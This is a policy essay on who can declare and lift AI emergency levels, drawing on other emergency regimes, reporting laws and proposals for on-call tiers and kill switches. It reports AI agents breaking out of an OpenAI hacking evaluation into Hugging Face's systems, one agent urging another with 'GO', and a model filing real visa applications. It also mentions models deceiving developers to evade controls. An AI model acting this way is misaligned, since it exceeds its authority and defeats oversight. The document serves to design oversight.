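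For weeks the official estimate of the spill was 5,000 barrels a day. The final estimate was 62,000 barrels a day at the start, falling to 53,000 as the reservoir emptied. The commission's staff thought the low figures had hampered planning, particularly for an attempt in May to choke the well with heavy drilling mud. BP faced fines for every barrel spilled, and in 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. A firm that causes an incident may have both the best evidence of its severity and the strongest reason to understate it.

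The commission also described problems with the states. Louisiana sent officials to the unified command but gave them little authority, and most questions went to the governor's office. These officials did not meet the requirement that members be able to commit their organisations. Local leaders were used to hurricanes, in which the federal government supports the state, and many did not accept a law that put the Coast Guard in charge. A review commissioned by the Coast Guard also found that state and local officials had taken too little part in planning before the spill.

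### Several incidents at once

The oil reached so much of the coast that responders set up separate command posts in Louisiana and Alabama, while a team in Houston worked on the well. A unified area command oversaw them. An area command oversees several incidents, or several commands within one very large incident, and it is unified when organisations share authority over it.

An area command sets priorities among the incidents, allocates scarce people and equipment, and makes sure one commander's plan doesn't undermine another's. It has no operations section, because each incident's commander runs the work on the ground. It has authority over those commanders, unlike the coordination system that FIRESCOPE designed for sharing crews and engines.

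Setting priorities involves more than ranking incidents by severity. Suppose an area command has six specialist teams and two incidents. At the more severe incident, each of the first three teams would prevent $10 million of damage, and each additional team would prevent $1 million. At the other, each team would prevent $4 million. Sending all six teams to the more severe incident would prevent $33 million of damage, while sending three to each would prevent $42 million. The area commander therefore needs to know how much damage another team would prevent at each incident, which a severity level doesn't show.

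AI developers could face the same choice if one flaw let agents escape at three companies on the same day. Each company would keep its own incident commander, but all three might need the same few outside specialists. An area command could assign the specialists only if the companies had agreed to accept its decisions or a law required them to.

### A major cyber incident in the United States

Cyberattacks are closer to AI incidents because they cross borders quickly and mostly affect private companies' systems. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed in July 2016, divides the response among federal agencies.

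The accompanying scale runs from Level 0, an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to Level 5, an emergency that threatens lives, the stability of the government or essential services on a wide scale. Software firms usually do the reverse and give worse incidents lower numbers. An incident at Level 3 or above is "significant", meaning it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety.

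The directive does not make one person responsible for setting the level. The federal cybersecurity centres use the same scale so that agencies have a common view of how serious an incident is. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, also uses answers about the incident's effects, the attacker and the difficulty of recovery to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which corresponds to a level.

Responsibility for individual tasks is clearer. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint task force, leads on investigating and disrupting the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads on helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. A private victim remains responsible for keeping its own business running.

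For a significant incident, these agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. They do so if the National Security Council's senior committees or its cyber response group order it, or if two or more agencies that normally take part in the response group ask for it. They must also form one if a significant incident hits certain companies whose failure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. In December 2020 the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office formed a group after intruders tampered with SolarWinds network-management software that many agencies used. In 2021 the White House invited private companies to join another group, which dealt with attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

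The agencies in a coordination group keep their own powers and superiors, so the group is not a unified command, despite its name. Declaring a severity level gives them no authority over private firms. During the SolarWinds incident, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected program but could only advise companies to do so.

Donald Trump did not revoke the directive when he returned to office in 2025, and its division of labour appears to remain in force. Some of the bodies that work under it have changed. In August 2025 the intelligence office announced that it would fold the centre named in the directive into other units. CISA published a draft update of the national response plan in December 2024.

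These arrangements could cover an attack by AI agents on another company's servers, since that is also a cyber incident. The FBI would look for the attacker and CISA would help the victim. But the directive assigns nobody to make a developer stop its agents, which would have been the most useful step in July 2026. The directive would also be poorly suited to harm that an AI system caused without breaking into anything.

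### China's tiers of government

China's emergency plans link an incident's level to the tier of government that leads. The country divides most emergencies into four levels: general, relatively large, major and especially major. Counties usually lead the response to general incidents, cities to relatively large ones, and provinces to major and especially major ones. The national government takes over if an incident exceeds a province's capacity or the leadership decides to intervene. If an incident crosses a boundary, the lowest government with authority over both sides leads.

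Under this arrangement, agreeing on the level also settles who is in charge, which the American cyber directive leaves open. But it gives local officials a reason to grade an emergency low if they want to keep control or avoid attention. They may also lack permission to tell the public. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on television that the city had needed authorisation to disclose information about the coronavirus.

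China's leaders have added AI to this system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

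The guidelines mainly tell companies how to prepare and respond, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures against catastrophic risk underdeveloped. Location is also a poor guide to who should lead an AI response, because one service may have users in every province. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that several Chinese national bodies share oversight of AI, including the internet regulator and the industry ministry. China has no central authority for AI safety, though its government has much more power over technology companies than the American government.

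### Reporting an AI incident

Western laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to tell an official what has happened. A nuclear plant must report too, but it also has the power to declare a severity level that obliges others to act. An AI developer can fully meet its duty to report without changing what any other company has to do.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

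| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The law creates no power to declare an AI emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The law creates no power to declare an AI emergency |
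| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Hugging Face attack shows that the definition of an incident can determine whether a company has to report it. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

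The longest delay came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report, so even a law that covered the attack would have done little to shorten it. OpenAI told the public the day after it recognised its role, well within a 72-hour or 15-day limit. A shorter deadline doesn't help unless the developer also has a duty to look for incidents, or the deadline runs from when the evidence first becomes available, as it does at a nuclear plant.

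*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar weakness in the definitions. Both SB 53 and the AI Act usually require harm to have occurred before a developer must report. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer may know about the theft but be unable to see what the thieves do next. SB 53 has one important exception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

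### The Super Intelligence Force

The US has no equivalent federal law. Delo reports that incident-reporting bills have stalled in Congress, and that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

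The group's first case involved Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting process.

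No statute yet backs that "must". On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He described the government as "the cop on the beat", but the Force is not a regulator and can only recommend measures to the president. The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force does not manage incidents either. The department set it up in November to pursue criminals and foreign states that misuse the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

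In early December the emphasis was still on self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech article on a meeting between officials and AI companies, reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance with the accord. An auditor may find that a company handled an incident badly, but usually only after the incident has ended.

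Congress could go further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary on the November elections, Wiblin sees signs of large majorities for mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches". He notes that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Mandatory reporting would give officials information, while a kill switch would need a rule about who may use it.

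### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI incident can also look like an attack by another country. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station's computers, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel and continue a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. Bessent said again on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

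The details of the US-China agreement were still unclear in mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and "who sits at each end". An attack by AI agents can spread in under half an hour, as the one on Hugging Face did. If officials answer the channel between the two governments only in office hours, an explanation might arrive after the other side has retaliated. A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't told it, and in the United States companies have no federal duty to tell it.

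Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

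The channel is for exchanging warnings. Neither government has said that a message from the other would require it to raise a level, pause a model or do anything else.

### Proposals for an AI emergency response

Researchers have suggested several ways to organise the response, but they say much more about what should trigger it than about who should decide.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, focuses on cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. The researchers found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments work with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers write and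 practise their own escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. The main recommendations therefore leave the first decision to escalate with developers and name no official who would declare an emergency for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues would also start with the developers. Chinese regulators would require each company to adopt a frontier safety policy that commits it in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. The company would test its own models and act on the results. The paper compares this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison also fits the approach's limits, because officials would still need to grade an event in progress. Companies could also set different thresholds for the same danger.

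The framework that Gomez and colleagues propose grades events as "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, or "discard". An assessor works through eight criteria, beginning with whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it falls within the framework's scope. Three kinds of event lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. For other events, the assessor considers whether several incidents share a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. A near miss that reveals a danger to others can lead to an alert.

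The researchers tested the framework on ten incidents. Five were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. One test concerned sexualised deepfakes that the chatbot Grok produced without the subjects' consent, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the five-level harm scale, so the assessor had to consider the images together.

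Applying the scale still required judgement. Escalation on grounds of harm requires Level 4, but by the scale's written descriptions the deepfakes did not reach Level 4 in any category. They scored 3 in several, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. The paper nevertheless classifies the case as severe enough to escalate, partly because regulators had clearly treated it that way. This may well be right, but an official using the same scale at night could defend either escalating the case or not.

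"Loss of developer control" is also open to argument. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task by 27 June, so an assessor could have escalated that day, more than two weeks before California's officials had an attack to assess against their own threshold. But the researchers' loss-of-control test case, in which an autonomous agent's aims diverged from its user's, was ultimately classified as an alert.

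Somebody also has to apply the framework. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that this person must have the necessary data, which may be spread across companies and intelligence agencies. A developer that spots a theft of its own weights can't see that three competitors have had similar thefts. This is a reason to give at least part of the decision to a body that receives reports from all developers, although the framework does not create one.

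In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sets out three classes of measures for much worse emergencies. Class 0 includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Class 1 includes shutting down networks and denying an AI system computing power. Class 2 extends to shutting down electricity and other critical infrastructure, even if this causes catastrophic damage, to prevent human extinction or a comparable outcome.

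Gruetzemacher would divide authority according to the cause. If AI systems get out of hand by accident, for instance because they interact too quickly for people to supervise, automatic circuit breakers would stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall. If a system is deliberately resisting human control, officials with national security powers would authorise each step. But responders may not know the cause in time, and the measures are so destructive that a false declaration could itself be a disaster. The framework sets aside detection and verification, so it doesn't settle who would determine that an incident was deliberate or that it had reached Class 2.

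### Whether anyone can declare an AI emergency now

No public body in the United States or the European Union has a specific power to declare an AI emergency level that binds several developers. The Super Intelligence Force makes recommendations, and the American agencies' practices for control incidents are voluntary. Officials in California and New York receive reports, and a coordination group under the cyber directive organises federal agencies.

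The European Commission has the strongest specific power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can fine a provider that ignores a demand to restrict or withdraw one. But it deals with providers individually, so to stop five companies from running similar models, it would need grounds for five demands. The Act also doesn't tie any prearranged measures to a declared severity level. Chinese officials could probably order companies to act under the general emergency system, and the four levels for AI incidents already exist. But the published guidelines don't amount to a tested rule that lets one official stop several developers' models by declaring a level.

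General emergency powers could fill part of the gap. In the United States, declaring a national emergency unlocks only the powers that Congress has written into other laws, and few of them suit AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. It might apply to stolen weights running on foreign computers, but hardly to an American company's own agents. The Communications Act lets the president close some communications facilities, but its broadest powers over wired networks apply only in war or under the threat of war. Using it to stop one model could cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

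The president could also claim authority without a clear statute. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. An AI company could comply with such an order and sue later, but if it doubted the order was legal, it might spend the first hours consulting lawyers.

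A governor may have a stronger legal position than the president. In a state of emergency, California's governor can exercise all the state's police power, which Gavin Newsom used in March 2020 to order residents to stay at home. State law gives cyberterrorism as an example of a condition that can justify such an emergency. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, and the office that receives their incident reports under SB 53 also coordinates the state's emergency response.

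No governor has tried to pause AI models in this way. An order might not apply to data centres in other states, and federal officials could oppose it. The governor would also have to decide during the emergency which models to stop, what the companies could keep running and what evidence would allow them to restart, because nobody has yet written rules for this.

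## The case for a designated on-call authority over AI emergency tiers

A governor who wanted to pause several companies' AI models would have to improvise, and OpenAI's August report left open who may approve a restart of its own experiments. The practice at nuclear plants, where one officer on every shift has the duty to declare an emergency, could address both problems. A developer or a government could create a similar post for AI and staff it at all hours, with one named person on call at a time. That person could raise the AI emergency tier, a declared level of emergency that carries set measures, without asking a manager or calling a meeting. The measures would start as soon as the tier was declared.

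Three tiers are enough to test the idea. At Tier 1, the developer cuts the affected agents off from the network, saves their logs and tells the heads of safety and security. At Tier 2, it pauses those agents' runs and any other runs that use the same systems. At Tier 3, it withdraws a model from everyone, including paying customers. The person on call declares the tier and a separate incident commander runs the response, because someone who did both could become as overloaded as Inspector Sexton was in Manchester.

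### Proposals that come close

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government runs a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Any employee, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A senior colleague, serving by rotation as the point of contact, would carry out the halt without judging whether the alarm was sound. The employee might then have an hour to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams, and word of a credible threat would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours.

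*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each leading AI laboratory contain an independent team with the power to stop a short, published list of actions. These include starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. One person would hold this power and would not report to the chief executive. The paper does not describe an on-call rota or emergency tiers. A company can schedule most of the listed actions, so that person would seldom have to decide at night.

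OpenAI now lets staff who are paged for a severe alert end an experiment, but it has not said which of them decides. *AI incident response plans*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to establish who can make the "no-go" decision to pause operations. It also recommends designating a person or team to oversee the response plan, but overseeing the plan is a different job from deciding what to do about an alert.

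None of these proposals combines a single on-call post, tiers with preset measures and a separate rule for lowering the tier. That combination is a reconstruction, and so is the argument for it, which needs six premises:

1. Waiting for certainty costs more than a false declaration.
2. A group decides too slowly.
3. The person on call will understand the signal.
4. That person can withstand commercial pressure.
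5. The declaration will bind the people who must act.
6. Lowering the tier is as well governed as raising it.

### When a pause does harm

Waiting plausibly does more harm than a false declaration when the declaration would pause only an internal test. Pausing ExploitGym would have left some computers idle. Withdrawing a product that people depend on is a much bigger step, and the US government caused such a withdrawal in June 2026.

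*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The public model did not return worldwide until 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. The order also interrupted the work of a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had special access to the other model. If the danger was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the stop may have done more harm than good.

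A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez compares AI with chemical plants, where operators must shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the process was containing. A hospital or power company that has built an AI system into its work might need a similar shutdown sequence. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

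These are good objections to a single switch that turns everything off. They matter less if each tier has its own threshold, so that a 2% chance of real danger might justify Tier 1 while Tier 3 requires well over 50%. A developer can also stop an agent without withdrawing the model. As Perez explains, a model only produces a request, such as to send an email, which ordinary software carries out. Revoking a password or closing an account can stop a harmful action while other customers keep using the model. The premise is therefore sound for Tier 1 and for most internal experiments at Tier 2, but it is often false at Tier 3, which weakens the case for letting one person declare that tier alone.

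### One person, a committee or a crowd

AI agents act quickly, which leaves responders little time to meet. OpenAI's agents went from having access to one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes.

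But individuals also wait. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. Everyone present was allowed to stop the escalator, which is an argument for making it a specific person's job. Yet the school police chief at Uvalde was supposed to take command and did not, and OpenAI's on-call staff, who were responsible for assessing the June alert, let the evaluation continue.

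Naming a person makes a deadline enforceable, although it doesn't ensure that they will act. If the person on call has not decided within 30 minutes, the developer can apply Tier 1 by default, and everyone will know who didn't decide. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lacks this advantage because it applies to several teams.

Groups can also decide quickly. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. This is quick because nobody has to persuade anyone else. Part of a group's delay may come from the time it takes to inform its members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials, which began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than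 one. A similar channel could make group decisions practical for Tier 3, although an hour would still be too long to wait before isolating an agent that is stealing passwords. The premise that groups are too slow should therefore be limited to groups whose members have to agree before they can stop anything.

### Recognising the signal

The June alert, which staff investigated and misjudged, is the best evidence against assuming that the person on call will understand the signal. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring afterwards "nothing short of negligence". That may be too harsh on the leaders who handled the July outage, since they did not know about the message board.

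Researchers disagree about what the person on call should look for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no common one, which they warn could lead to "crying wolf" over lesser events. They propose three degrees: deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which causes great harm and is difficult to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent, as in human extinction. These degrees are useful for planning, but an engineer looking at a port sweep can't know how much harm it will eventually do or how hard it will be to stop.

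The person on call needs criteria they can check in the logs. IANS recommends thresholds for scanning, unauthorised access, credential use and attempts to bypass controls. It also recommends set actions for isolating the agent and investigating before restoring its access.

Preset triggers like these cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. ExploitGym tests hacking, so its designers might well have exempted scanning from the list. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules move discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger rather than removing it. Some signals will also fit no trigger, and a person will have to judge them. Perez adds that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs action, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Regular drills may help people stay vigilant. A second or third reviewer may help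 with both problems, but only if the reviewers make different mistakes.

### Three reviewers

Suppose that three reviewers look at each signal. Each recognises a serious signal with probability 0.7 and wrongly escalates a harmless one with probability 0.05, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may raise the tier, the developer misses a serious signal only when all three miss it, so the chance of catching it is

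1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

The chance that at least one of them escalates a harmless signal is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. If two of the three must agree, the chance of catching a serious signal is

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784,

and the same calculation with 0.05 gives a false escalation rate of 0.007.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the reviewers' errors are correlated. In this scenario, all three reach the same verdict half the time, perhaps because they accept the same explanation, and judge independently the rest of the time.

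| Rule | Serious signals caught, independent errors | Harmless signals escalated, independent errors | Serious signals caught, correlated errors | Harmless signals escalated, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 14.3% | 83.7% | 9.6% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.9% |

The best rule depends on how much the measure costs. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 signals are serious. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the any-one rule catches about 19 of them and raises 140 false alarms, while the two-of-three rule catches about 16 and raises 7. If every declaration costs the same, true or false, the any-one rule is better only when catching a serious signal saves more than about 36 times that cost. That is about $360,000 if Tier 1 costs $10,000, and catching an escaped agent could plausibly save that much. If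 Tier 3 costs $100 million, the saving has to exceed $3.6 billion. This favours letting any reviewer declare Tier 1 and requiring two for Tier 3.

The table counts against the original proposal, because requiring two of three reviewers to agree does better than relying on one on both measures. The case for one person therefore has to rest on speed and staffing. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before holidays, and three posts take about thirteen. Reviewers may also fail to answer in time. If each has only an 80% chance of answering in time, and silence counts as a vote against escalating, the two-of-three rule catches 59% of serious signals and a single reviewer catches 56%. If the chance of an answer falls below about 71%, the single reviewer catches more.

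This kind of correlation halves the benefit of extra reviewers. Under the any-one rule, the share of serious signals that everyone misses rises from 2.7% to about 16%. Under the two-of-three rule, false escalations become four times as common. If the reviewers always agree, all three rules give the same results as one reviewer.

OpenAI's responders in June all knew they were looking at a hacking test, and two more people from the same shift would probably have accepted the same explanation. Someone from the team that had seen the message board in May would have been a more useful second reviewer, even if they were no better at judging alerts in general. For the same reason, a developer that wants three reviewers should choose them from different teams and have each record a verdict before hearing the others.

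### Commercial pressure

Stopping a leading model can be very expensive for its developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An employee who considers withdrawing a model whose revenue is supposed to pay for such agreements will know that her managers would prefer to keep it running. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions, and neither company survived.

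Rosenbacke and colleagues propose several protections for whoever holds the power to order a stop. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no laboratory could cut off a supervisor's pay for disagreeing with it. Each laboratory would publish who holds each power and who may override it, and the record of any overridden warning would name the person who overrode it. NASA similarly sends software that could endanger astronauts to a separate team with its own managers and budget.

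An independent person is likely to know less about what the agents normally do, and so to be worse at recognising the signal. Hastings-Woodhouse would even keep the point of contact away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. This is sensible for someone who only follows instructions, but someone who has to judge a signal needs to examine it, although they could work from logs without talking to the model.

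Independence doesn't guarantee action either. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want evidence that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. To judge a supervisor, they prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge rather than stops, since a high number of stops could reflect either vigilance or poor controls earlier on.

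There can also be pressure to stop too often. An employee might sabotage a project in the name of safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, and requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. A more common problem may be fear of blame. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failures without really controlling it. If the developer punishes every missed signal but no false alarms, the person on call will soon escalate everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision on the evidence available at the time. They compare judging by outcome with judging a surgeon by his patients' death rate, which he can keep low by refusing the sickest.

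An employee can probably withstand the pressure at Tiers 1 and 2, where a mistake delays some research and she can point to preset triggers to justify her decision. It seems much less likely that one employee would withdraw her company's main product on her own judgement, even if the on-call rota puts her in charge.

### Making the declaration bind

A declaration has no effect if nobody has connected it to the controls. According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying development or withholding a release, but none covers halting a model already running.

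Perez also used two language models from different companies to classify reports of harm caused by AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analysed, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, somebody in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it, while cases involving agents and physical machines mostly lacked the technical means. The percentages are approximate because AI models made the classifications, but the results suggest that giving a named person authority would help least with the systems that most resemble OpenAI's.

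The developer therefore has to build the stop before it appoints somebody to use it. The stop is safest in the ordinary software around the model, where the agent cannot alter it. The developer also has to verify who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrator privileges and shut itself down because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If forged messages can change the tier, an attacker can raise it to shut down the company, and an agent might lower it.

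Binding several companies is harder, but they could sign a contract that lets a shared official declare a tier for all of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a precedent from before the United States had a central bank, when the New York clearing house examined member banks after rumours of trouble and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a contract covers only its signatories, and any other developer could gain customers while they paused.

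The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off access and shut down a system. After a defined incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to take those steps. The bill had not passed when Perez wrote in October. A developer could make a declaration binding on its own staff within months, but making it binding on competitors would require their agreement or a new law.

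### Coming down again

Emergency powers can outlast the reason for them, as the American national emergency over Iran has for more than four decades. An official who could impose Tier 3 might misuse it to punish a company in an unrelated dispute. This would be hard to detect if the government disclosed as little as it did about the June order. It published neither the directive nor its legal basis, and disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

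Hastings-Woodhouse has two rules for ending a pause in a government project. More senior people must approve the pause as it gets longer. Before training resumes, the technical team must give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to run. The rules conflict if time runs out, nobody senior has approved a longer pause and the team can't yet show that the system is safe, because the first rule is then a reason to restart and the second a reason to wait. The board has the final say, but somebody has to decide what happens until it meets.

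Whether a restriction stays in place by default could depend on who is harmed by the delay. An internal experiment should stay stopped until somebody shows it is safe to resume, because the delay mostly harms the developer. A restriction on a public product should lapse after a few days unless an independent body renews it and publishes its reasons, because the delay harms people who had no part in the decision. Any details that would help an attacker could go in a confidential annex.

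The person who raised the tier should not be the only one who can lower it, since they may want to prove they were right. The manager whose project is waiting should not make the decision either. A tier can also come down in steps. Anthropic restored access to its models in stages in June, which let it check whether the new filter worked before everyone returned. A developer could meet all these conditions with a few pages of written rules. An official's power over public products would be harder to limit, because the official might control both the evidence and the decision to renew.

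### Four variants and the June alert

A single designated person might not have changed much on 27 June. OpenAI already had staff on call, and one named engineer with the same information could easily have reached the same conclusion. The table sets out four other arrangements.

| Variant | Who raises the tier | Who lowers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open alarm | Anyone on the staff | A designated person | False alarms multiply with the number of people watching |
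| Split tiers | On-call staff for Tiers 1 and 2; executives or officials for Tier 3 | Somebody at least as senior as the person who raised it | Those who hold the highest tier are furthest from the evidence |
| Automatic stop | A monitor, at a preset trigger | A person, who must give a reason | It covers only dangers that its authors foresaw |
| Outside official | An official, in addition to the developer | The official, subject to renewal by an independent body | The official depends on what companies report |

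The open alarm resembles the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without fear of punishment. It might have helped before the alert, because the team that saw the message board in May could have raised the tier itself. It would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, because an open alarm helps only if somebody is worried, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone who wanted to stop the evaluation but lacked permission. An open alarm also produces more false alarms in a large company. If twenty employees independently assessed a harmless signal with the error rates used above, the chance that at least one would escalate it is 64%.

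Split tiers would have given the responders a less disruptive option. OpenAI describes a decision about whether to stop the evaluation. Staff who thought a full stop excessive might still have accepted Tier 1, which would have cut the agents off from the package service and saved their messages. Tier 1 would also have alerted the heads of safety and security, so the leaders who handled the July outage might have known about the message board before the restart. But Tier 1 would have covered only the agents in that evaluation, and many other runs used the same service. Reaching those runs would have required Tier 2, and responders who saw no need to stop one evaluation would probably not have paused all of them.

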